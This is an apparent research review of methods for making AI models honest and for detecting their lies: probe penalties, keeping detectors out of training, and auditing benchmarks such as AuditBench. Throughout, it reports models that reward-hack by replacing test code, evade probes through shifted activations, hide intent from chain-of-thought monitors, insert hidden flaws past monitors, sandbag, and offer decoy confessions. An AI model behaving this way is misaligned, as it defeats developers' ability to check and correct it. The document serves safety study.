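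For the direct method, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and differentiated through the probe to limit the rise in toxicity. The share of toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without the probe and to 35% with it. The training probe's AUROC was also slightly lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, which may be a sign of mild evasion.

These results are consistent with the view that direct pressure degrades a probe more than indirect pressure does, but they provide little evidence for it. Each experiment was a single run with 100 test prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three replies. The two methods also had different aims, with the indirect one meant to reduce toxicity and the direct one meant to stop it from rising.

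The sycophancy penalty worked too, although Papadatos and Freedman did not use it to train a model. They had a model write up to 32 pieces of feedback on a poem and selected the one with the highest reward. Selecting from more candidates made the feedback depend more on whether the user liked the poem under the ordinary reward, but less under the penalised reward. This shows that the probe's score contains useful information, but not what would happen if a model were trained against it.

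### Penalties for cheating on tests

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested probe penalties where the rest of the reward encouraged reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how training scores the task. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems that it could "pass" by replacing the function that ran the tests. They used detectors for cheating rather than lies.

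In three preliminary runs, the team found that a penalty from a linear probe eliminated cheating, even though the probe was right only about 80% of the time. The later study used ten runs for each method, trained for longer and used a different kind of probe. The model still learned to cheat in most runs, whether the penalty came from a probe or an AI judge.

The detectors' mistakes were a problem partly because they followed a pattern that a model could learn. The researchers also simulated detectors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their mistakes at random, leaving no pattern to learn. These prevented cheating as well as or better than real detectors with the same or higher accuracy. Accuracy measured before training is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work as a training signal, as the 2 − 3*t* calculation also showed.

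Unlike Goodfire's reward probes, this probe read the activations of the model being trained. The models first exploited mistakes that the probe had made from the start. Later, their activations also shifted, so the probe scored their text lower than it would have scored the same text in the original model. This happened even though the probe's score was used only as a penalty, so a developer cannot rule out this kind of evasion just by not differentiating through the probe. The activations did not shift when the researchers dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, although the models in some runs still learned to cheat.

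Light penalties did not stop the cheating. Heavier penalties stopped more of it but tended to shift the activations more, and at the heaviest setting 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers. More capable judges held up better during training, even though all had done about equally well beforehand.

### When honesty is the easier policy

Prasad and colleagues' explanation, that good behaviour was easier to learn than evasion, resembles OpenAI's argument about confessions. The programming experiment allows a rough test of it. Code that compiles earns 0.5 points, passing the tests earns 3, and a flag from the detector costs 3 under the standard penalty. Suppose that the model solves a share *s* of problems honestly, and that the detector catches a share *t* of cheats and wrongly flags a share *f* of honest attempts. The average rewards are

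honest attempt: 0.5 + 3*s* − 3*f*

cheating: 3.5 − 3*t*

Honesty earns more reward when *t* − *f* is greater than 1 − *s*. If the model can solve 20% of the problems, the detector's true positive rate has to exceed its false positive rate by more than 80 percentage points. If the model can solve 49%, a gap of just over 51 points is enough.

Wong and colleagues made this change, replacing hard problems with easier ones so that the model's initial success rate rose from 20% to 49%. Models then cheated less, both with and without a detector. Without one, the share of runs in which the model learned to cheat fell from 100% to 60%. Expected reward cannot explain this drop, because undetected cheating always earns more on average than an honest attempt that might fail. Presumably the model solved problems honestly often enough that training reinforced this before the model discovered how to cheat.

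However, the ease of being honest cannot be the whole explanation. Honesty was easy in Cundy and Gleave's conversations, since the true answer was in the prompt and the original model gave it most of the time. On-policy training with a mediocre detector still led models to lie, because an undetected lie earned twice as much reward as a true answer.

The behaviour that the rest of the reward encourages seems at least as important. The closest comparison is with Wong and colleagues, who also used a probe against hallucination. Their model wrote short biographies and was rewarded for the number of facts as well as for accuracy, so it could gain reward by inventing facts. A simple probe penalty did not reduce the inventions, and an improved version reduced them by only 9%. The probe had detected 68% of the bad examples it was trained on but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement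 learning. Goodfire's reward, by contrast, did not reward the model for leaving a false claim in place. The two studies also differ in the size of the model and in whether the probe read a frozen copy, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause. A penalty can still work against a conflicting reward, since a more capable judge with a lower threshold reduced the inventions by 86%.

The coding agent from the holiday-bug example can always be honest simply by saying that it could not find the fault. But if labellers prefer a false claim of success, the detector's signal has to outweigh that preference. Cundy and Gleave recommend a true positive rate above 90% on the relevant kind of lie, which few detectors reach on unfamiliar kinds. They also recommend off-policy training, a strong drift penalty and a separate detector that is not used in training.

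A developer can use a less accurate detector if she removes the reward for lying. If an undetected lie earned 1, the same as the truth, a careless lie would earn 1 − 2*t* on average, which is less than 1 for any detector that catches some of these lies. Even a model that had learned to evade the detector completely would gain nothing by lying.

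## Keeping a detector independent of training

A developer who trains a model against a lie detector also needs some way to tell whether the model became honest or learned to evade the detector. The case for keeping at least one detector out of training has four premises, all open to objection: the developer needs a measure that training has not shaped, optimising a measure weakens it as evidence, related measures may weaken along with it, and good measures are scarce.

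### Why a developer needs a separate test

Suppose a developer trains the coding agent from the holiday-bug example until graders like all of its reports. The reports will then look good whether or not they are true, so she needs evidence from something the training did not reward. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) suggests looking at the chain of thought and the activations, because both may contain things that training discourages a model from showing in its output, such as an intent to misbehave. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz proposes a blanket rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the process that produced it or on the techniques they use to inspect that process.

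One can fairly object that nobody yet has a detector worth protecting, but that is not a reason for a developer to train on a better one. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the Google DeepMind paper on why deception detectors are hard to evaluate, says in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that he does not trust any existing lie detector. He also regards the evidence from model internals in Anthropic's system cards as experimental.

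A detector's score may also not be convincing evidence on its own. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that people will take drastic action only if the evidence ultimately rests on behaviour they can understand. A high score from a probe would probably not persuade a company to withdraw a model. The score could still help investigators find an input on which the model does something plainly bad, but not if the model has learned to evade the detector. This use therefore also depends on keeping the detector independent of training.

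### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence a developer can lose. Suppose that a training method is equally likely to produce an honest or a deceptive model, that honest models pass a test 90% of the time, and that deceptive ones pass 10% of the time. If *p* is the probability of honesty before the test, *a* the pass rate of honest models and *b* the pass rate of deceptive ones,

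probability of honesty after a pass = *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

This gives 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. Now suppose the developer trains against the test, and deceptive models learn to pass it 80% of the time. A pass then raises her confidence from 50% to only 53%.

| Deceptive models that pass | Confidence in honesty after a pass |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 90% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 50% | 64% |
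| 80% | 53% |
| 90% | 50% |

A failure also becomes less informative. After the training, the chance that a failing model is honest rises from 10% to 33%, so the developer has less reason to discard it.

These calculations hold *p* at 50%, although the purpose of training against the test is to raise it. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* makes this objection, and it is easiest to see with odds:

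odds of honesty after a pass = odds before the test × *a* / *b*

With the untouched test, the odds go from 1:1 to 9:1. With the weakened test, *a* / *b* is only 1.125, so the odds before the test have to be 8:1 to reach 9:1. Training would have to raise the share of honest models from 50% to about 89%. Above that share, the developer is better off having trained on the test.

That is possible, but she can't tell from this test whether it happened, because most models of either kind now pass. She needs another measure to learn that training raised the share of honest models to 89% rather than 55%. The objection therefore supports training on some detectors, as long as the developer keeps others out of training.

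Another objection is that a model may not learn to evade the detector. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised coding agents when a monitor detected signs of cheating in their chain of thought. A little of this training made the agents more capable and better behaved, but with too much they hid their intent and kept cheating. Josh Levy, in a comment discussed in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), points out that the monitor had access to the agents' reasoning but not their actions. Hiding their intent may therefore have been easier than solving the problems honestly, and a monitor with access to everything might have had a better effect.

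An Anthropic experiment described in the same post supports him. Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws in code while evading monitors. When the monitor read only the code, the model used its reasoning to devise subtler flaws. When the monitor also read the reasoning, the model used it to argue that the flaws were harmless. When the researchers trained against both monitors at once, reasoning no longer helped the model succeed. Training against more monitors may leave less room for evasion, but it leaves fewer monitors for checking the result.

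### Retraining until a model passes

A developer could instead run the test only after training, discard any model that fails and train another. Matt MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025) that this is much safer than training on the test. In his example, only 10% of the available training ideas produce an aligned model, one that pursues what its developers want. The test has the same error rates as above, and misaligned models can easily learn to pass it.

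If the developer trains against the test, a model that passes is still only about 10% likely to be aligned. If she instead picks ideas at random until one produces a model that passes, the probability is 50%, which is what Bayes' rule gives for a single pass. MacDermott compares the two cases to looking for a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a sentence. The first person who can do it probably speaks French. But if someone has put up a poster with the sentence and a large prize for translating it, the first person to succeed may have looked up the translation.

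In MacDermott's example, 18% of models pass, so the developer would have to train between five and six models on average to get one that passes. The developer may not be able to afford that. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* describes a hypothetical company that gives up after discarding several training runs that cost $10 billion each.

The 50% figure also assumes that the attempts are independent. According to the same reply, this is very unrealistic, because successive runs may differ in only a few settings and one community of researchers came up with all the ideas. Suppose instead that the developer keeps using one method, which has an even chance of being sound, and that a sound method always produces honest models while a flawed one always produces deceptive models. The test's errors are still independent between attempts. A flawed method then has a 59% chance (0.9⁵)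 of failing the test on all five attempts, and a 41% chance of producing at least one model that passes.

So if an outsider hears only that a model passed within five attempts, her confidence should rise to 71% instead of 90%. If she also hears which attempt it was, the result can be very different:

| Attempt that produced the first pass | Probability that the model is honest |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% |
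| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 4 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0.1% |

Each failure divides the odds of honesty by nine and the pass multiplies them by nine, so the pass cancels only one failure. A company that reports only its final test result leaves out most of the evidence.

Real development probably falls between these two cases. A developer will change something after each failure, and the change may remove the flaw or only make it harder to detect. MacDermott accepts that repeated testing can select for models that happen to suit the test, but says this is much less of a problem in ordinary machine learning than training on the test. After a failure, it is better to find out which training idea was bad and drop it than to run the same method again and hope for a pass, which wastes the information from the failure.

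### Detectors that weaken together

Suppose the developer trains on detector A and keeps detector B out of training. If deceptive models still pass B only 10% of the time, passing B is as strong evidence of honesty as before. If learning to evade A also raises their pass rate on B to 50%, the developer's confidence that a model passing B is honest falls from 90% to 64%.

Mitrani, sassanb and colleagues, in *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks*, found that training a model against a monitor can lead it to obscure dangerous reasoning in tasks it has never seen. Baker and colleagues had proposed training only against monitors that read the model's output, but *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this can still lead a model to obscure its reasoning. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking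 reasoning too. And because the answer comes after the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning.

Detectors can also become less accurate when nobody trains against them. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues trained models on programming problems that they could pass by hard-coding test answers, as the holiday-bug agent did. The AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, even though training included no probe penalty. The models had also become more willing to call hard-coding acceptable, so they may no longer have represented it as deceptive. Developers therefore have to retest a detector as the model changes, even if they keep it out of the reward.

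Nanda objects that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, includes many techniques, so if linear probes stop working, more complex probes or activation oracles may still work. Taufeeque and colleagues' results partly support his view. A new probe trained on examples of hard-coding from the same problems detected it perfectly, so the information was still in the activations, but not where the old probes could detect it.

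But the researchers could train the new probe because they knew which answers were hard-coded. A developer looking for a kind of lie that nobody has noticed has no such labels, so she has to rely on the kind of general detector that failed.

Nanda is wary of repeatedly retraining the probe during training, for example every 100 steps. He expects that developers who trained against one frozen probe could still fit another afterwards, whereas repeatedly replacing the probe would put pressure on the model to become impossible to probe at all. A commenter replied that a model that had moved its representations once might keep moving them in ways that a new linear probe could follow. Taufeeque and colleagues found that periodic retraining made little difference to how honest their models became, but that doesn't settle Nanda's concern about whether probes would still work at the end of training.

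### The dispute over model internals

The case for using a detector in training is strongest if developers have many others. Nanda thinks they may. He also argues that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, so it is inconsistent to allow training on a model's outputs but forbid training on its activations. Some goals may be easier to specify using activations, such as behaving well for the right reasons and not just because someone is watching. He wants researchers to find out what happens when models are trained this way, including whether training against a probe makes other tools work less well, but he does not claim that companies should train their best models this way.

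*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes at length a comment by the critic Bronson Schoen, who denies that the standard is inconsistent. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the chain of thought, and then the activations. If she trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, she may have produced a model with disguised activations, and she has nothing left to check.

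Nanda replies that "activations" covers many measures with different weaknesses. He is probably right, but the total matters less than how many working measures fail for different reasons. His distrust of current lie detectors suggests that this number is small. Twenty probes that all track obedience amount to one measure, so a developer who trains against any of them has no independent check left among the others.

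Schoen also worries that companies will adopt any useful method that nobody has shown to cause obfuscation, when they should first show that it doesn't. His example is the chain of thought, which Anthropic at first trained on directly. OpenAI had to publish a paper to establish that doing so was dangerous.

Nanda answers that if a company failed to check, outside researchers easily could. But he adds that critics would have to show not only obfuscation but also that the method fails at its job or that the tool it breaks is important. This leaves the burden of proof roughly where Schoen says it is. Nanda's standard may be reasonable for deciding what to study, but it is risky for deciding how to train a powerful model, because a tool that nobody has yet proved important may later turn out to be needed.

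The two sides also disagree about how soon this will matter. Nanda wrote in February 2026 that modifying a leading company's training systems to use activations would be such a nuisance that he would be very surprised if it happened soon. Commenters on his post thought the changes would be straightforward, and one estimated they would take a few days. Another noted that reward models with a linear final step are already much like probes on a network's last layer. By July 2026, Goodfire was privately testing a platform for training language models, on which it had reproduced its method of using probes as rewards.

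### Training on some measures and reserving others

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for forecasting AI development, has proposed a less absolute rule than Mowshowitz's. His rule lets developers train on some measures of good behaviour if they reserve others and train on nothing remotely similar to those. A July 2026 review of experiments on training with model internals endorses this rule and rejects a general ban. No type of measure is off limits in advance, but developers must keep some measures for validation whose failures are unrelated to those of the training measures.

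The review's case for training on internals depends on further conditions:

- The developer should use the detector's score as a reward and not differentiate through the detector.
- The penalties for being flagged and for drifting from an honest starting model should be high. In Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments, high enough penalties produced honest models that passed as many tests as models with no incentive to cheat.
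- Honest behaviour that earns a high reward should be easy for training to find. In one experiment, the only way to earn the reward was to produce harmful text that a probe missed, and about 30% of the resulting evasion came from changed activations and not from different wording.
- The probe should read a frozen copy of the original model, as Goodfire's reward probes did.

Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* describes a related condition, in which reward cannot directly alter what a system has learned about the world. This would make it harder for the system to remove the evidence that a detector uses. Ordinary language models lack this separation because the same updates change the whole model, though a frozen copy of the model provides some of it.

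The rule leaves a developer to decide which measures to use in training. The review favors training against probes rather than chain-of-thought monitors. After training against one probe, researchers can fit others to different data or layers, but if training moves a plan out of the written reasoning, no chain-of-thought monitor will find it. People can also read a chain of thought directly, whereas they need a tool to interpret activations. In Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments, when models evaded a probe by writing different text, a reader could usually tell from their reasoning what they were doing.

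The weak point is that the detectors must be unrelated. Two detectors may degrade together under training, or may have missed the same lies from the start, and researchers have only begun to measure either problem. To check whether two detectors miss the same lies, researchers need examples that both miss, which are the hardest to collect. Until such measurements exist, a developer can at least choose a reserve detector that uses a different kind of evidence and different training data.

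She also has to decide what to do when the reserved measure detects misbehaviour. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests describing the misbehaviour in general terms and training the model on the principle it broke, since a simple penalty is more likely to teach concealment. If the misbehaviour is scheming, the post recommends not deploying the model. These responses all let some information from the detector reach training, but much less than a penalty on every answer does.

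### What developers do

Developers' public commitments mostly concern the chain of thought. In *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers prefer, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice". It also asks them to publish tests of how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. The Forum treats chain-of-thought monitoring as one of several layers of protection, because some harms require no complex reasoning and advanced models may learn to hide their intentions.

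OpenAI released a set of these tests in April 2026 and added results for earlier models, including o3 and GPT-5, to their system cards. Repeating the same tests on successive models can reveal a gradual loss that no single result would show.

In practice, companies do shape the chain of thought during training. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" method does so directly, by fine-tuning a model on examples of reasoning about safety rules. In the method as OpenAI first described it, the judge that grades answers during the later reinforcement learning does not see the reasoning. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* considers the fine-tuning relatively safe because the reasoning and answers in the examples agree, which gives the model little chance to learn to hide a plan.

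OpenAI is also using classifiers that read activations, together with automated investigators, to watch its models' reasoning and tool use, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026). If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they halt the process. Halting a process puts far less pressure on a model to evade the classifier than lowering its reward for every flag would.

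A company can also train on a measure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed chains of thought to the training signal. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected a smaller number of Opus 4.6's training episodes, mostly near the end. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided how much it wanted to avoid this. An auditor who relies on a reserved detector therefore needs records of what each grader could see during training, as well as the company's statement that it kept the detector out of training.

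## How the three approaches support one another

A developer who made one of the three approaches work well would gain much of what the others offer. If she could train an honest copy of the coding agent from the holiday-bug example, the copy could read the original's reports and pick out the false ones. With a reliable lie detector, she could choose examples for training an agent to be honest. If she could extract what the agent believes about its own code, she could label its statements as honest or dishonest and use the labels for honesty training or lie detection.

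### Turning one method into another

Wang and colleagues trained a copy of the original model to be honest, then built their best lie detector from it. Such a detector works only if the copy knows what the original knew when it made the statement being checked. This is plausible for general facts, which the copy inherits, but less certain for something the original worked out during a long task, because the copy sees only the transcript.

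Li and colleagues tested this by having the original GPT-4.1 carry out tasks with a secret objective, then questioning their fine-tuned version about the transcripts. The fine-tuned version detected secret objectives slightly less well than when it had done the tasks itself, and it revealed fewer details. It was also easier to mislead with a decoy, an innocent second objective included in the prompt as a cover story. But a developer who uses the fine-tuned version only for auditing can leave the working model unchanged and avoid the side effects of honesty training.

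A detector can support honesty training by supplying labels or rewards, as long as the model does not learn to evade it. A detector could also elicit knowledge. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* suggests writing an answer on the model's behalf and checking whether the detector flags it as a lie. For example, the staff could ask whether the rewritten scheduling system fails on any public holiday, supply the answer "no", and read the detector's score. A series of such questions could narrow down the fault.

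This requires a detector that works on answers the model would not have given, and FAR.AI's team considers it an open question whether such detectors are practical. Errors also accumulate across questions. If a detector is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets ten questions in a row right only 35% of the time.

A solution to elicitation would be the most useful of the three. Someone who could extract a model's beliefs could label any of its statements, including those that no human can check. Those labels would also be the right ones for honesty training. In Li and colleagues' experiments, honesty training lost most of its benefit when the labels contradicted the model's beliefs. This is only indirect evidence that solving elicitation would help, because repeated questioning was enough to establish the model's beliefs in those experiments.

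Labels produced by an elicitation method could do harm if the method were a human simulator, which reports what a human would believe. Honesty training on these labels would teach the model to say what people expect, and a lie detector trained on them would flag true statements that surprise people. The developer might not notice, since every label would look right to her.

Honest models and lie detectors could help with knowledge elicitation, but only if they also work on statements that nobody can check. Converting one method into another therefore does not remove the problem of getting it to work on those statements.

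### The 2025 auditing exercise

The best evidence on combining methods comes from auditing exercises, in which researchers give a model a hidden flaw and investigators try to find it. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an exercise in which four teams examined the hidden-goal model, which secretly tries to please reward models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the goal. FAR.AI's team points out that the team that failed had only black-box access.

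Because only one team was in that position, the result could reflect its skill as much as its access. Human auditors also cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built an AI investigator that could attempt it many times, using conversation, interpretability tools and a search through the training data. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single investigator found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

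If four independent investigators each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. If Anthropic ran more than four, either the investigators often failed for the same reasons or the combining step sometimes discarded the right answer. Success rates may also be lower on a new problem, because Anthropic used the same exercise to develop the investigator.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to success. The honesty prompts and lie probes that Wang and colleagues tried on this model did less well. An investigator who searches the training data doesn't need to establish what the model believes. If they find documents about the biases of reward models, they can test directly whether the model exploits those biases. But this works only if the training data contains a recognisable description of the flaw, and it may not when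 a model acquires a goal by accident.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

AuditBench extends the test to 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and hard-coding answers to impossible programming tests. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, two on example conversations and two on invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained every version not to confess, using a milder method on one of each pair and a stronger method on the other.

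An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the model. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right, so a successful run could still include nine wrong guesses.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
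| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in varied scenarios | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Honesty steering did more harm than good. It often produced confessions to faults the models did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false leads. The benchmark did not test lie probes or training data searches.

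The most successful tools may have worked by bringing out traces of training. One hidden behaviour is to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the investigator used the helper to have a model with this behaviour write user messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated these users and others. With the milder training against confession, this succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the model trained on conversations. None of the white-box tools helped.

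Those tools did better on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Conversation alone identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 and an activation oracle to 14, but the two best helper-based techniques each reached 15. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved the overall success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

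Useful evidence did not always lead to the right answer. On the model that hard-codes test answers, a sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator still asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. In a different test, Anthropic asked AI predictors to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Predictors with tools for reading activations did no better than one that saw only the transcript.

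Auditing gives much better results on easier targets. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs were easier targets in that nobody had trained them to conceal what they were doing.

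### Honesty training as an auditing tool

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe their own flaws rather than to be honest in general. They made hundreds of versions of one base model, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained one small set of added weights, the adapter, so that any of these versions would describe its own behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the adapter to a new version of the same base model and ask what that version has learned.

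On AuditBench, an investigator with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues reported 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues' figure of 58.0% would reduce the adapter's lead to one percentage point. With the adapter, a replica of the 2025 hidden-goal model disclosed 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it. Even with the adapter, the replica never disclosed that it was trying to please reward models, so an auditor would still have had to infer this cause from the behaviours.

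The main weakness is that the adapter tends to produce false confessions, in which a model describes behaviours from the adapter's training set that it does not have. The adapter also works less well on flaws already in the base model. In tests of two such flaws, models described them in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the flaw came from later training. A developer who wants to audit the base model may therefore get little from the method.

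### Confessions that an auditor can check

False confessions matter much less if the auditor can test them. After honesty training and prompting, Wang and colleagues' hidden-goal model confessed to preferring a particular way of naming Python variables, which an auditor can check with a few requests. The auditor cannot check the model's vague confession that it was "optimized to appear helpful" in the same way.

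Being able to check confessions also makes repeated questioning a strong alternative to honesty training. Suppose a model with a hidden goal names that goal in 10% of its answers, any model invents a false goal in 5% of its answers, and answers are independent.

| Answers sampled | Chance of at least one true confession | Chance of at least one false confession |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
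| 4 | 34% | 19% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 32 | 97% | 81% |

An auditor who can't check confessions learns very little from 32 answers, because 81% of models with no hidden goal would also confess to something in that many. If she can check them, the extra answers are clearly worth having because they will almost certainly include the truth, though she will also have to investigate one or two false leads on average.

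Wang and colleagues, who found four prompted attempts competitive with the best single attempt after honesty training, did not assume that every question was equally likely to produce an honest answer. For a question with *c* honest answers among *n* samples, they calculated the chance that a random set of *k* would include at least one:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. With 2 honest answers among 20, a set of four includes one 37% of the time. With none, the chance is zero however large the set. Repetition therefore helps only with questions that the model sometimes answers honestly.

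Training a model to conceal its behaviour can increase the number of times an auditor must ask before it confesses. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before such training, AuditBench models that had learned from conversations confessed in about 9% of answers. The stronger form of concealment training reduced this to about 1%. If answers were independent, an auditor would need 8 answers for an even chance of a confession before this training and 69 after it.

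An auditor who cannot check a model's confessions might instead believe whatever the model says most often. Li and colleagues used a version of this rule, counting a detail as revealed only if it appeared in at least five of ten interrogations. The rule filters out details the model makes up only occasionally, but it also discards a true confession that appears in one answer out of ten. Honesty training is most valuable when auditors rely on such a rule, because it can make the truth the model's usual answer.

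Even a consistent confession can be false. Li and colleagues also tried writing the start of the reply for Claude Sonnet 4, which had no honesty training. The model revealed every detail of its secret objective when it had no decoy cover story. When it had one, it mentioned the decoy in 97% to 100% of trials and revealed far less of the truth in three of the four tasks. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave the decoy in only 10% to 32% of trials. An auditor who relied on repetition would become more confident in the decoy. Being able to test the confession would let the auditor discover that it did not explain the model's behaviour.

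### Missing the same lies

Combining methods helps only to the extent that they fail in different cases. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of lies, and a reviewer checks any statement that either one flags. If their misses are independent, 4% of lies (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. If they miss the same lies, 20% get past both, and the second detector adds nothing.

Most pairs of detectors probably fall somewhere between these cases. If each misses a share *m* of lies and the correlation between their misses is ρ,

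share that both miss = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, both detectors miss the same 12% of lies. If the second detector instead missed 40% of lies but was independent of the first, both would miss only 8%, so the less accurate detector would be the better addition. Independence would also give the reviewer more false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of honest statements, two independent ones together flag almost 2%, while two that make the same mistakes still flag 1%.

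Methods built from the same data are likely to share their mistakes. Wang and colleagues used one collection of confessions about harmful system prompts for much of their honesty training. They also took examples from it for a prompt and derived their honesty-steering direction from a pair of its conversations. If that collection leaves out some type of dishonesty, all of these methods may miss it, and so may a lie detector made from the honesty-trained model. Agreement among them would then be weak evidence that a statement is true. For the same reason, a detector made from an honesty-trained model is a poor test of whether the honesty training worked.

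Different methods can also fail together because of a trait of the model being tested. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team produced five models, two of which performed below their ability on some tests. A blue team spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and deception probes, and classified only one model correctly. The red team had given the harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which made the transcripts look suspicious and also caused false alarms from the probes.

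The probes did correctly point to deception in one of the sandbagging models, where transcript analysis didn't help. In a second phase, the blue team could train the models, and a single correct example of a test question brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers. But this elicitation also improved some harmless models, so it didn't reliably show which models had been hiding ability, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

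All three approaches also assume that the model has a belief that questions, training or probes can reach. Li and colleagues warn that a model could learn to pursue an objective from examples without being able to put it into words. An honest version of that model would sincerely deny having the objective, a lie detector would classify the denial as honest, and an elicitation method would find no belief to report. An auditor who took these as three separate pieces of evidence that the model was safe would be mistaken, because all three results would come from the same failure.

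The introspection adapters give some reason to think this is uncommon, at least for flaws that researchers deliberately train into models. They produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models, and even very small adapters worked fairly well on a smaller model. This suggests that the information was already in the models in a form close to words. The other six models might have lacked it, or the adapter might have failed to reach it. In either case, an auditor who suspects a particular flaw can still test the model's behavior for it.

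## Who can apply each method

Sheshadri and colleagues built the AuditBench test models from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download, so investigators could use almost any tool on them. An auditor of a commercial model can use only the methods that the developer's access allows, so the method that did best in research may not be available to her.

### From queries to training data

An outsider who can only send queries and read replies can question a model about an earlier statement, repeat the question many times, and show the transcript to a judge. Some black-box methods need slightly more access. For example, writing the start of the model's reply requires an interface that accepts partial replies, and a developer can withdraw that option.

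A company that uses a coding agent usually has logs of the files the agent edited and the commands it ran. These logs are most useful for detecting false reports about the agent's work, where a monitor that read only an agent's actions did almost as well as the best probe. They are much less useful for detecting a hidden goal.

Token probabilities show how close a model came to giving another answer. Suppose a model would say "yes" to "Did you lie?" 2% of the time after an honest statement and 6% of the time after a lie. An auditor who sees the probabilities can read the relevant figure from a single reply. Without them, she has to ask about 300 times and count the yeses to tell the two cases apart with less than a 5% chance of error. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that token probabilities like these did about as well as a probe, so they may be the easiest useful thing for a developer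 to offer. They help less if the model reasons first, because the probability of its answer then depends mostly on the reasoning it has just written.

An auditor who can see a model's reasoning can use a chain-of-thought judge. OpenAI acknowledges that its results on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, depend on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators had rarely if ever seen such reasoning by January 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since shown their models' reasoning to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, for tests of their internal models.

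An auditor with fine-tuning access can train a copy of a model to be honest and then question it. She doesn't need the weights, because the developer can run the training on examples she supplies. But a fine-tuning service may reject some of the best examples. In Wang and colleagues' training data, the confessions follow system prompts that tell a model to deceive people, so a filter against harmful data might well block them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists unfiltered fine-tuning among the kinds of access that evaluators might need.

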